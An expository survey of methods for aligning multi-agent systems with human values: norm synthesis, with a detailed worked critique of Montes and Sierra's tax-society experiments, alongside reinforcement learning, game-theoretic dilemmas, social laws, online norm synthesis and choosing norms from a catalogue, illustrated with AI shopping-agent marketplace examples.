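# Norm synthesis and value learning as ways to align multi-agent systems

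## Agents, norms and values: the background

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment, where each agent's actions affect what happens to the others. The agents can be robots, people or programs, but the most relevant here are programs that pursue goals for somebody else. There are two main ways to align such a system with human values. Norm synthesis computes the rules that govern how the agents interact. Learning-based alignment trains each agent with rewards, demonstrations or preferences until its own choices reflect the values its designer wants.

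*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulator of a marketplace where programs from different firms trade with one another. Assistant agents shop for customers, service agents sell for businesses, and each runs as an independent client of one central server. The agents can have completely different internal designs, as long as they all use the server's protocol. The operator of such a market could change the agents or the platform's rules, such as which actions are available, what a listing has to disclose, and what a seller owes for shipping late.

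*BazaarBench* (2026) shows what changing the agents involves in a simulated consumer-to-consumer market. A hundred agents trade for 30 simulated days, each with an inventory, a maximum price for the item it wants and a minimum selling price. The experimenters then save the state of the market and switch every fifth agent to the language model they want to test, leaving the other 80 on the original one. The 20 switched agents keep their inventory and history. The experimenters can do this because they run all hundred agents.

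Operators of real marketplaces are often in a weaker position. On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant and then blocked the assistant, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reported that Shopify let Muse in. Amazon could not retrain Muse, which belongs to Meta, so it could only decide what Muse may do on Amazon's site. Meta controls how Muse behaves but does not write Amazon's rules. It built Muse to ask the user before a purchase and has a second agent approve whatever Muse sends to the internet, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (The Paypers).

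### States, joint actions and outcomes

*Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) provides a convenient version of the formal vocabulary, which comes from transition systems. A state *s* is a complete description of the system at one moment. For the simulated market above, it would cover who owns which item, each item's condition, the sales the agents have committed to, and the messages they have exchanged. A joint action *a* lists what each agent does at that step. Carrying out *a* in state *s* moves the system to a new state *s′*. The world is a triple (*S*, *A*, *T*), where *S* is the set of states, *A* is the set of joint actions, and *T* is the set of possible transitions (*s*, *a*, *s′*).

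Each agent chooses only its own entry in the joint action. A seller can cut its price, but whether the phone sells also depends on the other agents' actions. The number of possible joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. If 100 agents each chose from 31 actions at the same moment, there would be 31 to the power of 100 joint actions, roughly a 1 followed by 149 zeros.

A chain of transitions from the initial state is a path, and the last state on the path is its outcome, which is narrower than the everyday sense of the word. If the state records only holdings of money and goods, a market in which sellers cheat for 29 days and refund everybody on the thirtieth could have the same outcome as a market in which nobody cheated. Montes and Sierra judge rules by their outcomes, though they note that a designer could score every state along the path instead.

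### Norms

A norm is a prescribed rule that governs agents' behaviour, such as an obligation, prohibition, permission, tax or fine. Norms reduce the set of possible transitions, and therefore the set of paths the system can follow.

The literature also uses "norm" for conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that spread through a population without anybody issuing them. If buyers' agents drift into opening at 80% of the asking price and sellers' agents come to expect it, that is a convention, whereas a platform's rule rejecting any offer below 80% is a norm in the prescriptive sense. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) separates two strands of research. One studies explicit rules and how agents adopt or synthesise them. The other studies regularities that arise from repeated local interaction, and counts a norm as having emerged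 once a large enough share of agents follow it. Elsewhere the same paper distinguishes conventions, which persist through coordination alone, from norms, which rest on social regulation or the threat of punishment. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a hybrid approach in which designers start a system off with predefined norms and let the agents develop more. From here on, "norm" means the prescription.

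Software can handle a norm only if somebody writes it down precisely. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) uses a language in which an obligation has four parts: the agent that owes it, a condition under which it stays in force, the state the agent must bring about, and a deadline. A separate rule specifies what happens if the agent misses the deadline. In the paper's example, an agent called alice has three seconds to reach a certain state. If alice misses the deadline and is not in an emergency, she owes a fine, and a second norm gives another agent, bob, two seconds to collect it. If bob fails to collect it, he faces removal from the system. Even this simple example needs a rule for the agent that enforces the first rule. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives a more everyday example, in which a passenger without a train ticket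 owes a fine and a guard should throw the passenger off for refusing to pay.

Norms differ in whether an agent can break them. Alice's norm is sanctioned, meaning that she can break it but risks being detected and penalized. A norm is regimented if the environment makes the forbidden action impossible. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes regimentation as making some paths inaccessible.

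eBay has tried something close to each. From 20 February 2026 its user agreement prohibited AI agents that place orders without human review, and the file that instructs visiting bots declared checkouts to be for humans only. Such a file cannot fully keep bots out, as Maruccia, in *eBay bans AI agents from shopping, but hints at future approved bots*, pointed out, so an agent could still break the rule. By November eBay had begun to block some agents, Muse among them, even from browsing, according to Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*. An agent that cannot load the page cannot misuse it. The block leaked, though: access seemed inconsistent, and in some cases Muse sent users to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings. Regimentation is easy to assume in a model and harder to get on the open web.

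Montes and Sierra treat a regimented norm as the limiting case of a sanctioned one, reached when the probability of detection equals 1. If a seller gains 30 by misdescribing a phone and the fine is 100, cheating is profitable when the platform catches one such seller in five, because the expected fine is only 20. Catching two in five raises the expected fine to 40 and makes cheating unprofitable. But if the fine is only 20, a seller who is certain to be caught will still cheat, pay the fine and keep the remaining 10. Perfect detection therefore gives the same result as regimentation only if the penalty also exceeds whatever the agent could gain, or if the platform reverses the violation.

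The usual objection to regimenting everything is that some violations are desirable. *Governing Governance* gives the example of a driver who has to exceed the speed limit in an emergency, which a car with a hard-wired limit would prevent. A norm enforced by sanctions leaves room for the exception, but it also allows some violations that nobody wants, and it requires an enforcer. Yan and colleagues list three possibilities: a single authority, a subset of agents with police powers, or each agent enforcing the norms on itself. They consider the single authority impractical in large, highly distributed systems.

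### Values

To define what norms should achieve, the literature draws on psychology, above all Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory of basic human values. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance, and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Values are beliefs tied to emotion, so people who prize independence get upset when something threatens it. People also use values as standards for judging actions, policies, people and events. Schwartz distinguishes values from norms by their generality. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas a norm usually concerns a specific action or situation.

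People also rank their values, and the ranking has much of the influence on what they do, since most actions serve some values and work against others. Schwartz's example is going to church, which might express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. The value system of an agent or a society consists of its values and their relative priority.

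Schwartz derives ten basic values from the needs of individuals as organisms, the requirements of coordinated interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Seven appear in the church example, and the other three are power (control over people and resources), achievement, and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature). Montes and Sierra call this a theory of moral values, which seems a stretch given that the list includes power. The theory describes what people treat as important rather than which values a designer should promote, so a system could be very well aligned with the value of power.

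For computation, the most important step in the account is turning an abstract standard into a concrete goal. In Montes and Sierra's example, equality means an effective redistribution of wealth in taxation and an even split of the chores in a household. Both goals express the same value, and a program can measure them. Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* with gender equality, which at work means equal recognition for equal work in pay and promotion. Once a designer has picked the goal, a value semantics function can score each state of the system from -1, where the state strongly opposes the value, to 1, where it strongly promotes it.

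The rules depend heavily on that choice of goal. Fairness in a marketplace might mean that similar phones fetch similar prices whichever agent sells them, which suggests rules about pricing. It might also mean that no seller hides a cracked screen, which suggests rules about disclosure. The operator can't tell from the word "fairness" alone which reading to adopt. Montes and Sierra leave the decision to the system designer and count this as an advantage, because it keeps the meaning of the value under human control. Montes and colleagues would also have humans supply the goals. The approaches differ on where values belong, and Montes and colleagues place them inside each agent, with norms at the level of the system.

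### Rewards, policies and equilibria

Much of the recent work on training agents to behave ethically uses reinforcement learning. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) say in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that this trend has pushed aside the older philosophical literature. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy gives the probability that it will take each available action in every state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. Because the designer writes the reward and training produces the policy, a value can enter the policy only through something that affects the reward. When there are several objectives, such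 as profit and honest dealing, one method reviewed in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) combines them into one before training.

With other agents around, the best policy for one depends on the policies of the rest, and this is the province of game theory. A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting although all would be better off if all cooperated. The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the payoffs that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use:

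| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 for you, 2 for the other | 0 for you, 3 for the other |
| You defect | 3 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Defecting therefore gives a player 1 more whatever the other does, so it is the dominant strategy, and two selfish players end up with 1 each when they could have had 2. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ′, *s*₋ᵢ) for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *s*ᵢ′, where *u*ᵢ is the player's payoff and *s*₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies (*s* is a strategy here, no longer a state). An equilibrium need not be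 good for anyone, because the definition only rules out gains from changing strategy alone.

The same dilemma arises in larger groups. In the three-player public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues use, each player has 1 unit to keep or put into a pool. The pool grows by half and is then split equally among all three, so a contributor gets back only half a unit from its own contribution. If all contribute, each ends with 1.5 units. If one keeps its unit while the others contribute, it ends with 2 and they end with 1 each.

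In the two-player game, a platform can make cooperation the better choice, whatever the other player does, by fining defection more than 1. If the platform catches only half of all defections, the fine has to exceed 2. Another option is to keep the rules the same and train the players. An agent that gives the other's payoff more than half the weight of its own will also cooperate whatever the other does. Agents that give positive weight to the welfare of others are called prosocial. An untrained partner still does better by defecting, and gets 3 while the prosocial agent gets 0.

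Norm synthesis computes a normative system, the whole set of norms in force, without changing how the agents make decisions. It does not need access to the agents' inner workings, so Montes and Sierra use it for platforms whose host did not build the agents. It does need some model of how the agents will respond, because it scores norms by simulating the system under them. Learning-based alignment computes a policy for each agent while leaving the platform's rules fixed, and it needs access to every agent whose behaviour it is meant to change.

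## Searching for the norms that best promote a value

The host of a platform can seldom retrain the agents that use it, and often cannot inspect them, but it can set the fines, fees and permissions they operate under. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) proposes a way to compute those settings from a value the host wants to promote. Their 2022 paper, which supplied the formal vocabulary above, extends the method and adds tools for examining the results.

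The most direct way to give a multi-agent system values is to write them into each agent's reasoning, so that the agent consults them when it chooses a plan or decides whether to obey a rule. Montes and Sierra grant that such agents are easy to explain, but argue that this approach requires encoding a lot of information inside each agent, which the system's host cannot do for agents that somebody else built. Norms avoid this problem, and because Montes and Sierra judge norms by their outcomes, a designer can test a norm by running a simulation.

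### From a value to a set of numbers

The designer chooses the variables that make up the state, then writes the norms with blanks in them, called parameters. In a parking rule, the parameter is the fine, which can be any amount within a range, while in other rules it is just a yes or a no. The computer fills in every blank to produce a complete normative system, but it does not invent norms. Some other methods instead pick a subset from a catalogue of finished norms.

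Next, the designer writes the value semantics function *f*ᵥ : *S* → [−1, 1] for the value *v*. The fixed range of scores makes it easier to tell which of two values a set of norms promotes more strongly.

The alignment of a normative system *N* with the value *v* is the expected score of the final state:

Algn(*N*, *v*) = E[*f*ᵥ(out(*P*(*N*)))]

Here *P*(*N*) is a random path that the system can follow under the norms, "out" picks the last state on the path, and E is the expected value. To estimate it, the designer runs the simulation many times, scores each final state and takes the average. If four runs ended in states that scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the estimate would be 0.7. The last step is to search for the normative system *N*\* with the highest alignment:

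*N*\* = arg max Algn(*N*, *v*)

The method adapts an earlier framework that scored every transition from each agent's point of view and averaged the scores. In the 2021 paper, Montes and Sierra instead score the final state of the whole society, as an outside examiner such as a tax authority would. The examiner has to see everybody's situation, which Montes and Sierra consider reasonable for taxes because tax agencies in many countries already monitor income. They say the method would also work with individual scores if the agents could share them.

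Montes and Sierra search with a genetic algorithm, which is loosely modelled on breeding. It starts with 100 candidate normative systems with random parameters and estimates the alignment of each from 500 simulated paths of 10 transitions. To choose each parent, the algorithm draws two candidates at random and keeps the better one. A child's parameters lie between those of its parents or slightly outside. For example, if one parent has a fine of 40% and the other 60%, the child's fine can be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The children replace the old generation, except that the five best old candidates replace the five worst children so that the best candidate isn't lost.

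The search ends when a candidate scores above 0.9, when 50 rounds pass without improvement, or after 500 rounds. Gradient-based methods would need a formula for how alignment changes with each parameter, which a simulation does not provide. Montes and Sierra do not require genetic algorithms, and any search that can handle the parameters would work.

### The tax society

Montes and Sierra try the method on a toy society of 200 agents. Each agent starts with a random wealth between 0 and 100. At every step, the agents fall into five groups of 40 by wealth, from group 1 (the poorest) to group 5 (the richest). They pay tax into a common fund, the fund grows by 5%, and all of it goes back to the agents. Ten agents are evaders, who try to skip the tax every time but still receive their share of the payout.

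The society has four norms:

- Collection sets five tax rates, one for each group, as a percentage of an agent's current wealth.
- Redistribution sets the share of the fund that goes to each group, where the agents split it equally. The five shares have to add up to 100%.
- Detection sets the probability of catching an evader at each step. It cannot exceed 50%, to reflect how hard tax enforcement is.
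- The fine sets an additional fraction that a caught evader pays on top of the tax it tried to skip. No agent pays more than it owns.

That makes twelve numbers. The two values are equality and fairness, and each needs a function.

For equality, the function is *f* = 1 − 2 × Gini. The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. It equals the average difference in wealth between two randomly drawn agents, divided by twice the average wealth. When wealth is spread uniformly from 0 to 100, the average difference is 33.3 and the average wealth is 50, so the Gini index is 33.3/100, or 1/3, and the starting score is about 0.33. Montes and Sierra report 0.34 because their formula also counts each agent's difference from itself, which is zero. In a population of only 200 agents, this raises the expected score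 to about 0.337.

Fairness here means that evaders should suffer for evading. The function is *f* = 2 × (share of evaders in group 1) − 1, so it equals 1 when all ten evaders are in group 1, the poorest group. At the start about a fifth of them are, which gives 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, close to the −0.59 reported in the paper.

Montes and Sierra also search for norms that promote both values together. They multiply a state's two scores, so it has to do well on both to score highly. For example, a state that scores 0.7 on each gets only 0.49 overall. If both scores are negative, they make the product negative too, since otherwise a state that was bad in both respects would get a positive score.

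### What the search found

| | Equality | Fairness | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59% |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest group | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10% |
| Probability of detection | 44% | 45% | 31% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% |
| Alignment | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

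Montes and Sierra call these norms optimal, but the search stops at the first candidate above 0.9. The equality and fairness norms are very good, but better ones may exist. The search for both values together never reached the threshold and ended when it stopped finding improvements or hit its limit on rounds.

An alignment of 0.95 with equality corresponds to a Gini index of 0.025. Two randomly drawn agents then differ by about 5% of the average wealth, compared with 67% at the start. Because the rates are similar, richer agents pay more, while everyone receives a similar payout. At the start, the average wealth of the five groups is about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Ignoring evaders, one round of the equality norms changes this to about 23, 38, 51, 65 and 76. Much higher rates could make the poor agents rich and the rich ones poor, which would leave the society unequal again.

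Under the fairness norms, evaders are caught about as often as under the equality norms and the fine is slightly lower, yet on average more than nine and a half of the ten evaders finish in the poorest group. Montes and Sierra attribute this to the heavy taxes on the upper groups, where undetected evaders end up, and to the transfer of that money to the middle group, which consists mostly of compliant agents. They also point out that hardly any money enters or leaves the poorest group, so a poor evader has no way to get rich again.

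The first half of that explanation needs correcting, because undetected evaders pay no tax and high rates hurt only those who are caught. In groups 4 and 5, the evaded tax is 72% or 66% of the evader's wealth, and the fine brings the total to more than the evader owns. A caught evader therefore loses everything and drops to group 1, which receives only 2% of the fund. With a detection probability of 45%, an evader has a 99.7% chance of being caught at least once in ten rounds. A moderate fine is therefore enough, provided the tax is very high and the bottom group receives little of the fund.

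The combined norms use the same trap, with group 1 paying 2% and receiving 2% of the fund, and their fine is the highest of the three. Montes and Sierra suggest that the combined norms rely on the fine because it affects only evaders, whereas the fairness norms do not account for the harm to everyone else.

### How much each norm contributes

It is difficult to tell from twelve numbers which norms matter. Montes and Sierra therefore borrow the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a coalition's winnings among its members. (It has nothing to do with moral values.) Imagine switching on the four norms one at a time and recording how much the alignment rises with each. The rise can depend on the order, so the Shapley value of a norm is its average over all 24 orders. In symbols, the Shapley value of norm *n*ᵢ is

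φᵢ(*v*) = Σ [ |*N*′|! (|*N*| − |*N*′| − 1)! / |*N*|! ] × [ Algn(*N*′ ∪ {*n*ᵢ}, *v*) − Algn(*N*′, *v*) ]

where the sum runs over every subset *N*′ of the norms that leaves out *n*ᵢ, and |*N*| is the number of norms. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the norms in *N*′ come before *n*ᵢ.

Switching a norm off means setting its parameters to a baseline at which the society stays as it is. For the tax society, the baseline is no tax, no detection, no fine and an equal split of the empty fund. Montes and Sierra found this baseline by intuition and checked it by experiment. They have no general method for finding one, which could be a problem in a system with more complicated rules. With a suitable baseline, the Shapley values add up to the improvement over the starting state, which for equality is 0.95 − 0.34 = 0.61.

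| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

For equality, collection accounts for 0.50 of the 0.61, and the other three norms contribute close to zero. In the 2021 paper, Montes and Sierra conclude that inequality falls mostly when taxes are collected, before the payout, because a roughly equal payout only shifts everyone's wealth upwards. But such a shift lowers the Gini index, because the index divides by average wealth. In the one-round calculation above, nearly all of the fall comes from the payout. The Gini index of the five group averages is 0.32 at the start, 0.31 after collection and 0.21 after the payout.

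Redistribution has such a low Shapley value because its baseline is already an equal split. Switching on collection puts money in the fund, which the baseline then pays out equally, so collection's Shapley value includes the effect of both. The 0.03 for redistribution measures only the benefit of moving from an equal split to the slightly uneven one that the search chose, so it does not show that the payout hardly matters. With an exactly equal split, the index would have fallen to 0.22 instead of 0.21.

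Redistribution, detection and the fine get almost equal credit for promoting fairness, as expected of norms that work only in combination. A fine is useless without detection, and an evader that loses its wealth will not stay poor unless redistribution keeps it poor.

Montes and Sierra also check whether switching on a norm ever lowers the alignment. It never does for the equality norms, so those with values near zero add almost nothing to the baseline, whatever order the norms are switched on in. It sometimes does for the fairness norms and the combined norms. Taxes without detection are a likely case, because evaders keep their wealth and share in everyone else's money. Taxes may therefore help in some orders and hurt in others, so the zero for collection in the last column does not show that they are irrelevant to the combined value. The values in that column add up to 0.83, when they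 should add up to 0.66 − (−0.22) = 0.88, and rounding cannot explain the difference.

### When two values conflict

Norms that promote one value can damage another. To measure this, Montes and Sierra score each normative system on the values it was not designed for. They call a set of values compatible to degree *d* under a normative system if the system's alignment with each value is at least *d*.

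| Norms chosen for | Equality | Fairness | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms (starting state) | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Both combined | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Greatest compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The equality norms conflict with fairness, scoring −0.28 on it, but the fairness norms also promote equality. They score 0.60 on equality, well above the starting state, even though the fairness function doesn't refer to the overall distribution of wealth. An operator who looked only at the equality norms might wrongly conclude that the two values are incompatible.

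The last row comes from a separate search for the norms whose lowest score is as high as possible:

*N*‡ = arg max over *N* of ( min over *v* of Algn(*N*, *v*) )

The search found norms that score 0.74 on both values. Each value's alignment is an average over runs, and the lowest alignment is the smaller of these averages. Scoring each final state by its worse value and then averaging can give a different result. Suppose half of all runs end with perfect equality and a fairness of 0, and the other half end with perfect fairness and an equality of 0. Both alignments are 0.5, so the lowest alignment is 0.5, but the other method gives 0 because every run scores 0 on one of the values. Norms can therefore be compatible with both values on average even if no run satisfies both, so an operator who cares about every run would need a different target.

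Compared with the combined norms, searching for equality alone raises equality from 0.71 to 0.74 and lowers fairness from 0.88 to 0.74. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that the improvement in equality is small. The norms found by this search are also the harshest as written, with a fine of 85% and a detection probability of 45%. In the run that they plot, the society splits into two classes, one above 50 units of wealth and one below, with every evader in the lower class. The Gini index is still fairly low because wealth varies little within each class. It is therefore debatable whether the society deserves an equality score of 0.74, and whether the Gini index is the right measure.

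*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) reuses the tax society and treats the values as separate objectives from the start, instead of merging their scores. Its program looks for the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one value while matching or beating them on the rest. The agents then vote for a candidate on the front. The winner scores 0.80 on fairness and 0.86 on equality, which would be better than any compromise in the table above.

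The comparison is not like for like, though. Under the winning norms, evaders are caught 92% of the time, above the stated limit of 50%, and the five shares of the fund add up to 276% instead of 100%. The program may rescale the shares before paying out the fund, but the paper does not mention this. Riad and colleagues also list the fairness of the original equality norms as 0, when the published figure is −0.28. Their result is a reason to try multi-objective search on this problem, but it does not show that the search finds better norms under the same rules.

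A second experiment gives each wealth group its own value. The richest want the largest possible share of total wealth, for example, and the poorest want a low tax rate. The norms that win the vote tax the poorest group at 71%, the highest rate of any group, and score 0.29 on that group's value. The vote does little to protect the poorest agents because each agent picks at random which norm it cares about when it votes, so the final choice ignores the agents' values.

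### What the scores leave out

The fairness function counts only the evaders in the poorest group, so an evader in the second-poorest group has the same effect on the score as an evader who owns more than anyone else. Under the equality norms, an average of 36% of evaders finish in the poorest group, up from about 20% at the start, so the society has become fairer by the function's standard. But in the run that Montes and Sierra plot, most of the evaders become the richest agents in the society. A compliant agent that starts a round with 50 pays 13 in tax, gets back about 14.5 and ends with 51.5, while an evader that escapes detection keeps its 50, gets the same 14.5 and ends with 64.5.

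Montes and Sierra noticed the problem in 2021. They remarked that such a result goes against any sense of what a fair tax code should produce, but the formula does not capture that sense. A designer could repair the function, for instance by subtracting points for evaders in the top group, but would first have to look at the outcomes to learn that it needs repair. In a more complicated system, the fault may not show up in a single plot.

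The fairness norms have the opposite fault, since they harm agents that did nothing wrong. The poorest group always contains 40 agents and there are only 10 evaders, so at least 30 compliant agents are always in it. When the norms close off that group to keep evaders poor, these agents stay poor too. The norms also harm richer compliant agents. Again leaving the evaders aside, one round of the fairness norms changes the average wealth of the five groups from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 to about 13, 54, 92, 54 and 44. Compliant agents in the richest group lose about half of their wealth, while those in the middle group nearly double theirs. Montes and Sierra report that the fairness norms impoverish many compliant agents, most of whom end up in the lower half of the wealth range. None of this lowers the alignment of 0.93, because the function contains no term for compliant agents.

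The agents in the example also don't reason about the norms. The ten evaders evade at every step, however large the fine, and the other 190 always pay, however high the tax. Detection and fines therefore only move money in this society, without deterring anyone.

Self-interested agents would behave very differently under these norms. The combined norms tax groups 2 to 5 at 56% to 79%, and evaders are caught with a probability of 31%. Even if a caught evader lost everything, evasion would cost it 31% of its wealth on average, so an agent minimizing its expected payment in the current round should evade. The same holds for groups 4 and 5 under the fairness norms. When the tax is above 50%, no fine can make paying the better choice in that round, because the probability of detection cannot exceed 50% and an agent cannot pay more than it owns. An agent that looked further ahead might still pay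 the tax to avoid getting stuck in the poorest group.

If many agents switched to evasion, the fairness function would also stop working. With 100 evaders, at most 40 could be in the poorest group, so the highest possible score would be 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. Montes and Sierra say the function would need changing if there were more evaders than agents in a group. They left out the agents' reasoning to keep the example simple, and expect the best norms to depend on how the agents decide and on the mix of agents in the society. The method allows any model of the agents, so a designer could put self-interested agents into the simulation and run the search again. An operator who cannot inspect the agents would then have to guess how they decide. This weakens the argument from access, although a rough model of behaviour is still much easier to get than control over the agents.

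Later work by Montes and colleagues does model the agents' choices. The designer writes rules as if-then statements in a language inspired by the political economist Elinor Ostrom's framework for analysing institutions. A program turns the rules into a game tree, which lists the moves open to each agent at every point, then uses standard tools such as the Nash equilibrium to predict which outcomes self-interested agents will reach. The designer scores those outcomes with a value semantics function, as before. Each rule has a priority, so if the predicted outcomes score badly, the designer can add a rule that overrides the old ones and have the program build the new game. This removes what Montes and colleagues call a major limitation of the original method, which has to restart its search whenever somebody adds a norm.

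## Other ways to generate norms automatically

Montes and Sierra's method requires a designer to write everything in the norms except their numerical values, and a simulation to test them in. An older line of research aimed only to stop programs from interfering with each other. The methods that followed differ mostly in what the designer has to supply: a complete model of the system, a definition of conflict, a catalogue of candidate norms, or just a goal.

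### Social laws

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) study social laws, which are restrictions that let programs by different programmers coexist. Before the system starts, the designer chooses a law that limits what each agent may do so that every agent can still reach its own goal. The paper's example is mobile robots.

For example, robots might move one square per tick on a four-by-four warehouse floor. If every robot takes the shortest route to its goal, two robots can meet head-on and block each other. A simple social law could prevent this by making all robots follow the same closed loop through all 16 squares, one square per tick. Because they advance together, no two robots ever land on the same square, and each can reach any square within 15 ticks. But a robot that wants the square right behind it needs 15 ticks instead of one, while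 on an empty floor even a trip between opposite corners takes only six.

*The Evolution of Artificial Social Systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005) describes the basic idea of the approach as using a social law to minimize the need for central control and for resolving conflicts while the system runs.

The loop also leaves the robots no choice of route. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) looks for the law that constrains agents as little as possible while still letting them achieve their goals. With the extra freedom, a robot that breaks a wheel or gets a new task can change its behaviour without interfering with the others.

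All this assumes that the agents obey. Tennenholtz (1998) concedes that this is doubtful when each agent has a different designer, since obeying some laws might then be irrational. The designer of the laws also has to know in advance which situations can arise.

### Norms written while the system runs

Morales (2015), in *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems*, argues that designers of open systems don't have this knowledge, because agents come and go and third parties build them. He proposes a regulator, a program that monitors the agents' interactions and writes a norm when something goes wrong. The regulator needs neither prior knowledge of how the agents behave nor their help in writing norms. The designer supplies only a little domain information, such as what counts as a conflict.

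Morales tests the method on road traffic. A made-up junction shows how a norm might come about:

1. A car from the south and a car from the west enter the junction at the same time and collide. The regulator registers a conflict and looks at the moment just before it.
2. The regulator guesses which car's move was the source of the conflict, using its experience of earlier cases. Suppose it picks the car from the south, which had the other car on its left. It issues a norm that prohibits a car from driving forward when there is a car on its left.
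3. The regulator then monitors how the norm performs. Suppose the norm applies 100 times. Of the 60 cars that stop, none crashes, but 15 of the 40 that drive on do. The norm stays. If hardly any of the 40 had crashed, the regulator could drop the norm as unnecessary.
4. By now the regulator has issued similar norms for vans and buses on the left. It merges the three into one norm about any vehicle on the left. If the general norm performs badly, the regulator can split it up again.

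Morales develops five versions of the regulator. BASE only tries to avoid conflicts. IRON and SIMON also merge norms, so that agents have fewer to reason about. IRON merges them cautiously, while SIMON merges them more readily and has to revise those that turn out too broad. LION also tries to preserve as much of the agents' freedom as possible, much like a minimal social law. With DESMON, the designer can adjust how much evidence the regulator needs before it adds a norm.

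In the traffic simulations, the resulting norms prevented collisions. Morales also applies the method to an online community, where users' complaints about inappropriate content take the place of collisions. The regulator writes a norm once enough users agree there should be one.

The regulator can learn only from conflicts that have happened. That is acceptable when the conflicts are complaints or simulated crashes, but on a real road, cars would have to crash before it could learn. Avoiding conflicts is also a narrower goal than promoting a value. A norm that always makes cars from the south wait could prevent every collision and still be unfair to their drivers.

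### Choosing norms from a catalogue

Sometimes many candidate norms already exist, and the problem is which to adopt. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Parlement et Citoyens, a website where French citizens take part in lawmaking. By November 2017, 11 consultations had produced 1,411 proposed articles. Some proposals will contradict each other or overlap, and they will promote different values.

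*Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) treats the choice of norms as an optimisation problem. It distinguishes three relations between norms. Two norms are exclusive if they cannot both be in force, and substitutable if either can replace the other. One norm generalises another if it covers the same cases and more. A set of norms is sound if none of them conflict and none are redundant.

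In the 2018 version, each norm has a score from -1 to 1 on each value, and the society's ranking of its values determines how much each score counts. A solver looks for the sound set with the highest total. It can also consider the norms' cost and how many of the candidates they represent.

A catalogue of four norms for a phone marketplace is small enough to solve by hand. The scores here are invented, and the higher-ranked value counts double.

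| Norm | Honesty | Convenience | Total if honesty ranks first | Total if convenience ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all sellers must list defects | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| B: firms must list defects | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C: sellers may sell phones "as seen" | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 1.0 |
| D: sellers must ship within three days | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Norm A generalises B, and C is exclusive with both, so a sound set can contain at most one of A, B and C, with or without D. If honesty ranks first, the best set is A and D, with a total of 1.8, compared with 1.4 for B and D and −0.1 for C and D. If convenience ranks first, the best set is C and D, with a total of 2.2. To find the best set, the solver uses a variable for each norm, which is 1 if the norm is in the set and 0 if not. A forbidden pair becomes a constraint such as *x*_A + *x*_C ≤ 1. Serramia and colleagues report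 that a standard solver needs only a few seconds for 1,000 norms.

The answer depends on which relations between norms someone has entered. In an airport example, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues find four equally good sets from five candidate norms. One set allows all passengers to cross the border without doing anything further, but also obliges local passengers to fill in a form. The set counts as sound because the catalogue does not list these two norms as exclusive. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) uses a similar example and makes free crossing exclusive with every demand on passengers. Adding the missing relations is easy in a catalogue of five norms, but 1,411 proposals have almost a million pairs to check.

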